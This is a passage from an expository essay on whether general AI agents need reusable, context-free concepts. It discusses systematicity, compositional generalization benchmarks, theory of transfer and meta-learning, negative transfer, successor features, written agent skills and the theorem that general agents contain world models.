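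The advantage of reusable concepts depends on how many thoughts are possible. Two individuals and one relation give only four thoughts, and Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) note in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that a plain list is probably the most efficient way to store so few. Even 50 million entries would fit easily in a computer's memory, so the greater difficulty is learning them. At one thought per second, learning them all would take about 19 months.

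The gap also widens as the robot learns more. If it meets one new person, it adds one part and gains 100,050 possible thoughts, which is 50 × (1,001² − 1,000²). If it learns BELIEVES, it can also think that Ann believes that John loves Mary, and that one part adds another 50 billion possible thoughts.

Some connectionists proposed features that combine an individual with a role, such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient. ("Agent" here is the grammatical term for whoever does something, and "patient" is the term for whoever it is done to.) The robot would represent John loving Mary by turning on John-as-agent, LOVES and Mary-as-patient. It would need 1,000 agent features, 1,000 patient features and 50 relations, or 2,050 in all, which is still far fewer than a separate feature for every thought. But John-as-agent is then no more closely related to John-as-patient than to Mary-as-patient, so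 the scheme doesn't explain why a robot that can think of John loving someone can also think of someone loving John.

The features also fail when the robot has two thoughts at once. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, it turns on the agent features for John and Bill, the patient features for Mary and Sally, and both relations. If John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, it turns on the same six features. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the robot needs features as specific as John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary to tell the two situations apart. There are 1,000 × 50 × 1,000 of these, so the robot again needs 50 million.

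This doesn't settle whether INSIDE must be the same concept for jars, folders and countries. If the robot had a separate version of every relation for each of those three domains, it would need 1,000 individuals and 150 relations, or 1,150 parts, barely more than 1,050. But it would lose the thoughts that cross domains. If a third of the individuals belong to each domain, about two-thirds of the 50 million thoughts relate things from different domains. Most of these are useless, like the thought of France inside an olive, but a robot that tidies kitchens might need to think about a memory stick inside a biscuit tin. The count is therefore a strong reason to reuse a concept with new partners and in new roles, but a much weaker reason to reuse it across domains.

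### How far human thought is systematic

Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, argues that people can combine concepts across categories. If they could do so only within a category, the argument from new combinations would support only concepts that are reusable within a category. People who are told that John painted the chair red know what colour the chair is. A network could learn to draw this conclusion for green and blue as well if an earlier task had given it similar representations for all the colours, because most of what it learned about red would then apply to green. But people also draw the right conclusion if John painted the chair mango, although they know mango as a fruit, or "aka", the Japanese for red, even if they know no Japanese. Phillips argues that similarity cannot explain this, because people are unlikely to have had an earlier lesson that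 made mangoes similar to colours. Phillips gives examples rather than experiments, but few readers will doubt them.

In other cases people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest. O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, cite the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. People easily see whom to check in a bar if the rule is that only those over 21 may drink, but they do far worse with an abstract rule of the same logical form. If people applied one context-free concept of IF to both rules, they should do about equally well.

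The usual reply is that people have the general ability but sometimes fail to use it. This is plausible when the failure is a slip of attention. However, it makes systematicity hard to test, because a defender can explain away any failure as a lapse in performance.

O'Reilly and colleagues propose that the brain combines several kinds of processing, ranging from a lookup table to a purely combinatorial system. A lookup table stores responses and handles special cases well, but it cannot generalize to new ones. A purely combinatorial system processes each feature of its input independently. It generalizes readily, but it cannot handle exceptions or words whose meaning depends on context, such as "flies" in "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana". The researchers place evolutionarily older brain areas nearer to the lookup table and the prefrontal cortex nearer to the combinatorial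 system. They suggest that more context-sensitive processes act first, and that slower combinatorial ones take over if the first find no match. If they are right, human generality depends on having some reusable parts, but people do much of their thinking without them.

### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky agreed that connectionists had to explain systematicity, but he denied that the parts of a thought are the same in every context. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes networks whose numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. One could find out how such a network represents coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee. In a passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, Smolensky says the result would be quite different for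 a can, a tree or a man. Coffee is a hot liquid in a cup, a powder in a can and a fruit on a tree, so the results have only what he calls a family resemblance.

Smolensky's subtraction is in effect a test of whether COFFEE is additive. If it were, the difference would be the same for the cup and the can. He expects the two differences not to match, so COFFEE is not additive in his networks. It could still be mappable if each context changed it in a regular way.

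Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if SLOWER THAN is the same relation each time, and nobody has said how similar two relations must be for the inference to work. Both being transitive is not enough. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. FURRIER THAN is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris.

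The reply shows that an agent needs some way to tell that both premises use the same relation, but not that the relation must have the same representation in both. If context changes the representation by a known rule, later processing can reverse the change before comparing the premises.

### Parts without separate symbols

In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, Smolensky (1987) also set out the tensor product method, which lets a network combine parts without keeping a separate copy of each. Each role has its own list of numbers. The network multiplies each number for an individual by each number for its role, then adds up the results for all the individuals.

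For example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the agent role be (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). The relation would need a role of its own, but the example works without it:

- John as agent is (1, 2, 1, 2), and Mary as patient is (3, 1, −3, −1). "John loves Mary" is their sum, (4, 3, −2, 1).
- Mary as agent is (3, 1, 3, 1), and John as patient is (1, 2, −1, −2). "Mary loves John" is (4, 3, 2, −1).

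Averaging the two halves of (4, 3, −2, 1) gives (1, 2), the vector for John, so later processing can work out who does the loving even though neither sum contains a copy of that vector. The same calculation recovers any agent, including one the network has never represented as an agent before.

The example also shows that the argument requires mappable representations, but not identical ones. In the tensor product, John's representation changes with his role, but each role changes every individual's representation by the same linear rule. This makes the representations mappable, which is enough for new combinations. A more complicated rule would also work if it held for every individual. Additive roles would fail, because adding one list to John for being the agent and another to Mary for being the patient gives the same total as swapping the two lists, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves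 John" would be represented identically. Merely recoverable representations are not enough, because each new combination could require a new readout. A network that stored the agent and the patient in separate places could use identical representations, but it would not have to.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, present Smolensky with a dilemma. If mental processes in his networks respond to the parts of thoughts, he has at best shown how to build a symbolic system out of network units. If they do not, he has not explained systematicity. They object that someone can wire a network to be systematic or not, and that connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" between the two. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, added that Smolensky's lists of numbers encode the same tree structures that symbolic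 theories use.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa turned the objection against symbolic theories. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he described a machine that computes with symbols for John, Mary, Jane and three relations, and showed that having these symbols does not guarantee that the machine can recombine them. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that someone could contrive such a machine, for instance by allowing only one of the names to come first. They reply that this takes an extra rule, so symbolic systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default.

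This part of the dispute is about what explains the human mind, and it matters less for what a general agent needs. If Smolensky is right, networks can have reusable parts without symbols. If Fodor and McLaughlin are right, his networks have them because they run a symbolic system. Neither conclusion supports the view that representations made for each task are enough.

### SCAN and the coloured discs

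In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the question into SCAN, a test for neural networks. A network learns to translate commands such as "run and turn around right" into sequences of actions. In one version, "jump" appears in training only on its own, while the other verbs also appear in longer commands. The network then has to translate longer commands with "jump". Networks of the time translated more than 99% of the test commands correctly when the researchers chose those commands at random, but only about 1% in the "jump" version.

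*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes a later test, COGS, which tests new uses of words and new uses of phrases separately. In training, for example, "hedgehog" is always the subject of its sentence, and the network must then interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog." Phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, and the network must then interpret one as a subject. Small transformers, the type of network that underlies most language models, did well with words in new positions but badly with phrases.

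Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that a transformer could learn to be systematic if it practised on many small languages. Each language had four words for coloured discs and three words for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. One colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, and the network had to interpret it in combination with the operations. They called one version of their network perfectly systematic and said they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. GPT-4, then the leading language model, scored 58%.

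Goodale and Mascarenhas have since retested that version with the same examples and 100 new queries. It got 51 right and 25 wrong regardless of the words and colours used. Its success on the other 24 depended on the words and colours, which should make no difference. On one query, it was right 62% of the time when the held-out colour was green and 16% of the time when that colour was yellow.

The network was trained on operations that repeat something two to eight times, but it could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any operation that repeats four times, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times either, although its training included three and five. A network with one concept of repetition that it could combine with any number should be able to learn all of these operations. But this network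 was small and trained only on these miniature languages, so its failures are weak evidence about larger models with broader training.

### Variety in training

Moisio and colleagues argue that poor results on COGS are due to the training data rather than to transformers themselves. The data contained many nouns but few ways of building a noun phrase. When they added more ways, networks got better at interpreting phrases in new positions. They also made over a hundred variants of SCAN. Across their tests, variety in the training data was as closely related to success with new structures as with new words.

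Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found much the same with images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained networks to recognize two properties, such as colour and shape, from pictures that showed only some of the possible pairs. A wider variety of values and pairs helped the networks recognize new pairs, but more pictures of the same pairs did not. With enough variety, the representations became additive, so that a red square was represented by a list of numbers for red plus a list for square. They also proved that if the representations are additive, two pairings per value are enough for a network to recognize all the other pairs. With ten colours and ten shapes, a network could be trained on 20 pairs and recognize the remaining 80.

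A second result bears more directly on whether such parts are necessary. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what a network's representations must be like for a readout trained on some combinations to work on all of them. They assume that each property has two values, that the readout is a weighted sum trained by a standard method, and that retraining it on another suitable set of combinations would not change its predictions. Under these assumptions, the representations must be additive, and the change from one colour to another must be at right angles to the change from one shape to another, so that neither change affects the readout for the other property.

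This proves necessity only for networks that meet the assumptions. Uselis and colleagues call the assumption about retraining an idealization, and they note that a powerful enough readout could make almost any representation seem to work by memorizing the combinations. Their theory also treats a picture as a set of properties and leaves out relations between objects. When relations matter, adding up the parts can lose the information about which is which, as the example of John and Mary shows.

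Existing image models only partly fit the theory. A sum of separate parts accounted for 40–60% of the variation that Uselis and colleagues measured, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Models with a closer fit did better on new combinations, as one would expect if additive parts help. But the correlation could also arise because something else, such as better training, improves both.

### When a new combination is not really new

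Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, give a reason to distrust some of the successes. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to six-letter strings, then tested them on sequences that had not appeared in training. The problem is that some of the new sequences always or often give the same output as an old one. For example, one sequence might find the most frequent letter and then keep only vowels, while another does the same steps in reverse order. For "banana", both give "a". For "bubble", the first gives nothing and the second gives "e", because "u" and "e" are tied and ties go to the letter that comes first in the alphabet.

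A network that has learned the first sequence will therefore get many answers right on the second without combining anything. When Pruthi and colleagues removed all such overlap, the accuracy of networks trained only on the final answers fell to nearly zero. Networks trained to write out each intermediate step also did worse when functions appeared in positions or next to neighbours that were rare in training. This suggests that what they had learned about a function depended partly on where it occurred.

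The effect also appears in larger networks. Llama 3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, which is still far fewer than today's leading models have, got better at predicting the output of programs when Pruthi and colleagues added equivalent sequences to its fine-tuning data. Moisio and colleagues note that the largest models increasingly generalize to tasks and languages outside their training data. But as Pruthi and colleagues point out, outsiders mostly do not know what that data contains, so they can seldom be sure that a combination is new to a model.

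### Whether success refutes the argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a network could run a symbolic system, and that the symbols would then explain its behaviour. A network that handles new combinations therefore does not in itself refute them. If it does so without built-in symbols, however, it refutes the cruder claim that engineers must supply the symbols by hand.

It is harder to tell whether a successful network has learned reusable parts. The results on images suggest that some have, at least for properties such as colour and shape. But reusable parts may not help much, since Moisio and colleagues cite several studies in which networks had compositional representations but did not behave compositionally. Pruthi and colleagues' networks could also succeed without such parts when the test overlapped with training.

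To refute the argument, someone would have to find a network that handles a wide range of combinations that really are new to it, then show by intervening on its activations that no shared part is responsible. None of these studies reports such a network. Until someone finds one, it is reasonable to think that an agent with limited training needs parts it can reuse in new combinations. Those parts need only be mappable, however, and might not extend beyond one domain.

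## The argument from learning new tasks with less data

The argument from new combinations is about what an agent can do with things it already understands. A general agent also has to learn new things, often from a few examples. A kitchen robot in a new home might see the family load the dishwasher only ten times before it has to do the job itself.

When a robot learns a new task from ten examples, an enormous number of rules fit those examples. It can pick out the right one only if it already knows enough to eliminate most of the others. If its designers didn't supply that knowledge, it must have come from other tasks. Some researchers conclude that a general agent needs a representation learned on earlier tasks that it can use on new ones.

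It is hard to dispute that the robot must already know something. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) repeats the standard point that nothing can learn without a bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others. It is less clear that this bias has to be a shared representation.

### Steering, doorknobs and Japanese characters

Caruana trained small networks to steer a simulated car from a strip of road image 32 pixels wide. Some learned only to steer, while others also learned eight related tasks, such as finding the left edge of the road and telling whether it had one lane or two, using the same hidden layer for all nine tasks. Both kinds of network saw the same images, but the ones with extra tasks had a steering error 15.9% lower than the best of the steering-only networks. With images from a real robot's camera, the same method cut the error in locating doorknobs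 by 23.5%.

Some tasks gained nothing, such as judging the brightness of the line down the middle of the road. Caruana also points out that some hidden units can specialize in one task while the other tasks ignore them. Two tasks can therefore share a layer without sharing any concept.

These networks learned all their tasks at once. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, asked how earlier tasks affect later ones. He considered a learner that meets a stream of related tasks and has to find features that suit all of them. He proved that the number of examples it needs for each task is roughly *a* + *b*/*T*, where *a* is the number it would need if it already knew the right features, *b* measures how many sets of features it has to choose from, and *T* is the number of tasks. If *a* is 50 and *b* is 10,000, a single task takes about 10,050 examples, while 100 tasks take about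 150 each.

Baxter also describes an experiment in which a program used 400 Japanese characters to learn how to measure the similarity of two images. It then used the same measure to learn 2,600 characters it had never seen. This is clearly transfer, but the program transferred a way of comparing images, which is not quite what most people mean by a concept.

### How much a shared representation saves

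Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, calculated the saving for a simple kind of learner. Each input **x** is a list of *d* measurements, and each task is to predict one number from it. All the tasks use the same *k* features, each of which is a weighted sum of the measurements. (Here *k* is a number of features, not a context.) If **B** is the table of weights that turns measurements into features, the right answer in task *t* is

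*y* = **w**ₜ · **Bx** + noise

Only the *k* weights in **w**ₜ differ from one task to another. The learner first estimates **B** from *T* earlier tasks with *n* examples each. It then keeps **B** fixed and uses *m* examples of the new task to estimate the new task's *k* weights. Its average squared error, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is roughly

*kd*/(*nT*) + *k*/*m*

in units of the noise's variance. A learner that starts from scratch has an error of roughly *d*/*m*. Both formulas compare the number of unknowns with the number of examples. The table **B** contains *kd* numbers, and all *nT* earlier examples help to determine them. After that, the new task has only *k* unknowns instead of *d*.

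Suppose there are 1,000 measurements, 10 features and 100 earlier tasks with 1,000 examples each, and the learner gets 100 examples of the new task. The first term is 10,000/100,000, or 0.1, and the second is 10/100, also 0.1, so the error is about 0.2. If the learner starts from scratch, the error is 1,000/100, or 10. It would need 5,000 examples of the new task, instead of 100, to bring that down to 0.2.

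Comparing 0.2 with 10 overstates the gap. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the tasks are of a standard size, a learner that always predicts zero has an error of about 1. A learner that starts from scratch can do little better than that with 100 examples and 1,000 unknowns, so 0.2 should be compared with about 1.

The example is also a borderline case for Du and colleagues' theorem, which requires *n* to be well above *d* and multiplies the first term by a factor that includes the logarithm of *n*. For *n* = 1,000, that logarithm is about 7, which raises the total to about 0.8. With 10,000 examples of each earlier task, the total is about 0.19 even with the logarithm, so the saving is still large if the earlier tasks supply enough data.

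### Whether the earlier tasks reveal every feature

The saving depends on the earlier tasks being varied enough. Suppose the features that matter for containers are volume and fragility, but all the robot's earlier tasks were about how much a container holds. Its data contain nothing about fragility, and a million more examples of the same tasks would not help. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) show in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* that no method can recover a feature that none of the earlier tasks used. If the tasks use a feature only slightly, the learner needs correspondingly more data to find it.

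If the tasks are varied enough, however, the learner needs very little data about each one. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that with around *kd* tasks, or 10,000 in the example above, it can find the shared features from a few examples per task, even though these would be too few to learn any one of those tasks. This fits the earlier finding that a wider variety of training examples helped networks handle new combinations more than a larger number of similar examples did.

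The new task also has to resemble the earlier ones. The error of 0.2 is an average over new tasks that use the ten features about equally. For a new task chosen to be as awkward as possible, Du and colleagues can guarantee only

*k*²*d*/(*nT*) + *k*²/*n* + *k*/*m*

which comes to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 1.2. That is no better than always predicting zero. The actual error may be lower, since this is only an upper limit, but an agent that has to be ready for anything cannot count on the average.

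### What the theorems leave open

All these results assume that a shared representation exists. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) later extended the mathematics to networks with nonlinear layers, but it still assumes that one true representation underlies every task and that the learner can express it. It also assumes that the inputs for every task come from the same source. Du and colleagues' linear result is more flexible, but the inputs for earlier tasks must still vary in every way that the new task's inputs do.

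These assumptions are reasonable for many tasks in one domain, such as estimating the weight, volume and fragility of jars, but much less reasonable when the tasks involve jars, folders and countries. No list of 1,000 measurements applies to all three, so the theorems do not show that one concept of INSIDE would save data across these domains. A language model receives all its input as text, but it is still an assumption that the same features underlie all its tasks.

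The theorems also do not show that only a shared representation would help. A learner that ignores its earlier tasks cannot in general beat *d*/*m*, so an agent has to retain something from them. But it could keep all its old examples and work out the shared features only when a new task arrives. In the worked example it would have to store 100,000 examples of 1,000 measurements each, or 100 million numbers, whereas **B** contains 10,000. Like the immense table of right actions, this agent needs no stored concepts but uses far more memory.

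A learner can also store a representation and change it a little for each task. *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) constructs a set of tasks in which every answer depends partly on features shared by all the tasks and partly on an adjustment specific to each task. The adjustments involve measurements that vary a lot, so they affect the answers more than the shared features do. A representation trained as if every task used it unchanged captures the adjustments and misses the shared features. In the worst case, a learner with this representation does no better on a new task than one that starts from scratch, even after training on infinitely many earlier tasks.

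If training lets each task modify the representation slightly, the learner finds the shared features. With 1,000 measurements and 1,000 examples of the new task, its error is roughly 0.03, compared with around 1 for the fixed representation. This shows that requiring a fixed representation can keep a learner from using anything the tasks have in common, but not that this happens often, because Chua and colleagues chose the tasks to make the fixed representation fail. The modified representations are not identical, and it may be impossible to convert one into another, because a task's modification can add information that the common version lacks.

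### When earlier learning does harm

What an agent learned earlier can also make it worse at a new task, which researchers call negative transfer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) defined it formally in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. As *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) explains, this definition compares the same method's error with and without the earlier data, and the transfer is negative if the error is higher with the data. This differs from interference, in which tasks that use the same representation change it in conflicting ways.

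In *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (2018), a program learned to balance a pendulum upright and then had to balance a second one that differed only in having its control reversed, so a push to the left moved it right. A learner that started from the old solution needed many more trials than one that started from nothing. But a method that first worked out how the two pendulums differed reversed the old pushes and did as well as before. In terms of the four grades, a mappable representation was enough, but treating it as identical slowed learning.

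The results from language models are more mixed. One way to adapt a model to a task without changing its weights is to train a prompt, a list of numbers that goes in front of every input. *Mitigate Negative Transfer with Similarity Heuristic Lifelong Prompt Tuning* (2024) reports that accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 78.67% to 73.33% when training started from a prompt already trained on questions from Yahoo. Starting from an old prompt tended to help when the tasks were similar.

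Transfer can switch abruptly from harmful to helpful as two tasks become more alike. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) analyses this in perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks, and finds that the switch happens at a certain degree of similarity.

Negative transfer can occur even when the assumption about what tasks share is correct. Tripuraneni and colleagues note that a learner inherits any error in its estimate of the shared features, and that more examples of the new task do not remove this error as long as the features stay fixed. If the inherited error is 0.1, as in the worked example, the total error with *m* examples of the new task is 0.1 + 10/*m*, compared with 1,000/*m* when learning from scratch. Learning from scratch is therefore better once *m* exceeds 9,900. Shared representations help most when data about the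 new task are scarce, and can hurt when data are plentiful.

One way to prevent earlier data from harming learning on a new task is to filter out the data that have little to do with that task. Wang and colleagues found that this largely prevented harm in their tests, even when the earlier data were worthless. An agent that does this needs some way to judge which of its knowledge applies to the new task, so even if its concepts are context-free, the decision to use them depends on context.

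### Skills described from the agent's position

Acting in the world is very different from predicting one number from a list of measurements. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, and researchers have tried to make what it learns reusable. Konidaris and Barto's *Building Portable Options* (2007) addresses the problem that agents usually learn skills tied to one environment. For example, a robot that learns to leave a room by walking to a certain point on the floor plan cannot use that skill in a building with a different floor plan.

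Their solution was to describe skills in what they call agent-space, a set of features that mean the same thing in every problem the agent meets. These features often describe things relative to the agent. For example, "Turn the handle when there is a door within reach" works in any building whose doors have handles. Each skill has rules for when to start, what to do and when to stop, and the agent can apply all of them wherever it is.

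In *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) used a series of tasks to train a function that gives the agent hints about which situations are promising. These hints made the agent significantly better at a later, related task, even after very brief training. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) applies the idea to rules about what actions do. The more tasks an agent had faced, the fewer samples it needed to learn an accurate model of the next one, as we would expect from Baxter's formula.

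However, descriptions like these leave out information that the agent needs. A robot may know that turning the handle opens the door without knowing which room lies behind it. According to *Learning Portable Representations*, representations centred on the agent are not enough for planning by themselves, and the agent has to add facts about the specific problem. The agent can therefore reuse a general skill in each new building, but it has to learn the local facts again.

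The method also relies on the agent keeping the same sensors, which is a fair assumption for a robot that moves from one kitchen to another. The method is of little help to an agent that handles jars through a camera and an arm and folders through a file system, because nothing in its description of a jar within reach corresponds to anything in the file system.

### Keeping the goal apart from the environment

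Konidaris and Barto's skills are independent of place, whereas Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted knowledge that is independent of the goal. An agent normally learns the value of an action, which is the total reward it can expect afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. This value depends on both how the world works and what the task rewards, so when the reward changes, the agent has to learn all its values again.

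Barreto and colleagues separate the two. They describe each step by a list of features **φ** and assume that the reward for the step is a weighted sum of them, **φ** · **w**. For each way of behaving, or policy, the agent learns how much of each feature it can expect in total after an action. These totals are the successor features **ψ**. Because the reward is a weighted sum at every step, the total reward is the same weighted sum of the totals:

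value = **ψ** · **w**

Suppose a robot clears tables, and its two features are the number of dishes it puts away and the number it breaks. When it hurries, it expects to put away 10 dishes and break 2, so **ψ** is (10, 2). When it is careful, it expects to put away 6 and break none, so **ψ** is (6, 0). One family gives it a point for each dish put away and ignores breakages, so **w** is (1, 0). Hurrying is then worth 10 and being careful is worth 6. A second family also takes off 3 points for each broken dish, so **w** is (1, −3). Hurrying is then worth 10 − 6 = 4, while being careful is still worth 6. The robot can therefore work out that it should be careful in the second family's house before it handles any dishes there.

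The agent can often do better than by choosing one policy for the whole job. At each step, it can estimate how much reward each action would lead to under each policy it knows, then take the action with the highest estimate. It might hurry with the saucepans and take care with the glasses. Barreto and colleagues prove that this method is at least as good as the best of the old policies if the estimates are exact. If the estimates are off by up to *ε*, it falls short of the best old policy by at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the factor by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. When *γ* is 0.9, this limit is 20*ε*.

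The guarantee holds only if nothing but the reward changes. If the second family has carpet where the first had tiles, the robot will break fewer dishes when it hurries, so the successor features it learned in the first home will be wrong. Moving from jars to folders changes even more about how the world responds. So this method makes knowledge independent of one part of the context, the goal, but not of the environment.

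The choice of features also matters. Any reward can be written as a weighted sum of features, because the designer can always include the reward itself as a feature. But a feature that only restates one task's reward may not help with the next task. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee remains even when no weighting of the features exactly matches the new reward.

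### Concepts made of programs and networks

Successor features and portable skills are reusable, but neither much resembles a concept such as ORANGE or LEFT OF. Mao and colleagues, who proposed the shared vocabulary of concepts discussed earlier, build concepts of this kind directly. Each has three parts: the things it applies to, a short program, and a vector or network that connects the program to what the agent senses or does. ORANGE applies to one object, and its program compares a learned vector for orange with the network's representation of that object. LEFT OF does the same for a pair of objects. An action such as "put left of" also includes what must be true beforehand (the robot is holding the object), what should be true afterwards (the object is to the left of the other one), and a controller that moves the arm.

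The main example is a system that learns from pictures paired with questions and answers. It turns "Is there a box right of a cylinder?" into a program that finds the cylinders, finds what is to the right of them and checks for boxes. If the answer is wrong, training adjusts the vectors for the concepts involved. On CLEVR, a standard set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the system reached 98.9% accuracy with a tenth of the training data, 14% ahead of all competing systems. A related system could learn a new visual concept from one or a few examples, partly by reading sentences that related the new concept to ones it already had.

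Mao and colleagues also had the system match captions to scenes. It kept the visual concepts it had learned from answering questions and learned only how to turn captions into programs. Other researchers transferred visual concepts of this kind to a robot, which then had to learn only how to move the objects. These results support the view that reusable concepts save data. However, the caption task used the same kind of scenes as before, and concepts such as "orange" and "cylinder" mean the same thing in the robot's task. Recognizing that a jar and a country can both contain things would be much harder.

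People also supplied much of the structure. They wrote the basic operations, such as "filter" and "relate", and in many of these systems they listed the concepts in advance. The main example was trained on easy questions before hard ones. Newer systems remove some of this work by using language models to propose concepts and write the programs. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that most systems of this kind still serve one domain and share little with one another. They suggest that "close to" has a common core in every domain, and they propose building libraries of concepts around such shared cores. Their results so far show that concepts people designed for reuse can be reused, but not that an agent needs them.

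### Skills that agents write down

Today's large agents often store what they learn as written instructions or code. Researchers call these skills, and an agent can look them up when a similar task comes along. In *EconSkills* (2026), agents searched live websites for economic data. Without any skill, they succeeded in 123 of 300 attempts (41.0%) at new variants of a task. With one matching skill, they succeeded in 148 (49.3%) and took about 16 steps on average instead of 20.

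The skills that helped the agent had blanks for details such as which figure to look up. Giving it a record of an earlier attempt with only the answer removed did not help. This suggests that an agent benefits from knowledge that leaves out the details of the old task, at least when the new task belongs to the same family.

Results are more mixed when the skills come from other tasks. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) compared robot agents that had one skill for the task at hand with agents that had up to three relevant skills, some from other tasks. With more skills, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 35.9 minutes on average instead of 39.9, but its success rate on the first try fell from 67.5% to 52.5%. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra became more reliable and slightly slower. The agents with more skills also had to choose among them, so the skills from other tasks may not have caused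 the fall. When the agents had only a skill from another task, both were faster than with no skill, but only one was clearly more reliable.

The usefulness of a written skill can also depend partly on what else the agent using it knows. *Skill Transfer* (2026) describes a strong agent that completed a task because it added checks that the written skill did not mention. A weaker agent with the same instructions did not know to add them. Adding the missing steps to the instructions closed much of the gap between the two agents, without any change to the weaker one.

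Transfer inside the models is harder to judge. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that language models had trouble applying familiar algorithms in obscure programming languages, and they blamed training that mixes reasoning with knowledge. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. The studies of written skills are more recent, but those skills are text outside the network. These studies show that agents can save effort by reusing a general description, which an agent could do even if its network represented each task separately.

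## The argument from a coherent model of the world

A robot that reuses its skills still has to judge what each action will do in its current situation, which suggests another argument for shared concepts. An agent that succeeds at many goals must have a model of the world. A coherent model represents each thing only once, so a change the agent learns about in one task also holds in all the others. General agents would therefore need concepts that their tasks share.

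Suppose a family moves its olives from the cupboard to the fridge, and the robot finds out while unpacking the shopping. With a coherent model, the robot will look in the fridge the next time it needs olives for cooking, but with a separate model for each task, it will keep looking in the cupboard until it learns the same fact again.

Researchers have proved several versions of the claim that an agent needs a model of the world to succeed at many goals, but nobody has proved that the model must represent each thing only once. The evidence on that point comes mostly from experiments on small networks.

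### Reading a model off an agent's choices

A world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict how its environment changes after each action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have one, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that intelligent behaviour does not need one.

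The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state has a fixed probability *P* of leading to each possible next state. The agent can always observe which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. The world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. One of them might be a 0.7 probability that a closed jar opens when a robot twists its lid.

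The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in order, and the depth of a goal is the number of parts it has. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The agent chooses each action based on its goal and everything that has happened so far. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

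To find the probability that a twist opens the jar, Richens and colleagues' method gives the robot a choice between two bets. The robot has to twist the lid ten times, closing the jar again after each success. It can bet that the jar will open at most *r* times or that it will open more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one bet. Its best choice is the likelier one. If each twist has a 0.7 probability of opening the jar, there is a 35% chance that it opens at most 6 times and a 62% chance that it opens at most 7 times. A perfect robot therefore bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less, and on "at most *r*" when *r* is 7 or more.

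Someone who knows only where the robot switches can estimate the probability. A switch at 7 puts it between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 twists, a switch at 70 would put it between about 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

An imperfect agent may choose the wrong bet when the two are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is still limited:

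|estimate − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For *P* = 0.7, *δ* = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. At depth 10,001, it is at most 0.007. Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent (*δ* = 0.9) must be accurate to within about 0.02 at that depth. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand times, the agent with *δ* = 0.1 and depth 101 could be wrong by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability.

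Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to it. They still recovered a model with a low average error, and the error fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals.

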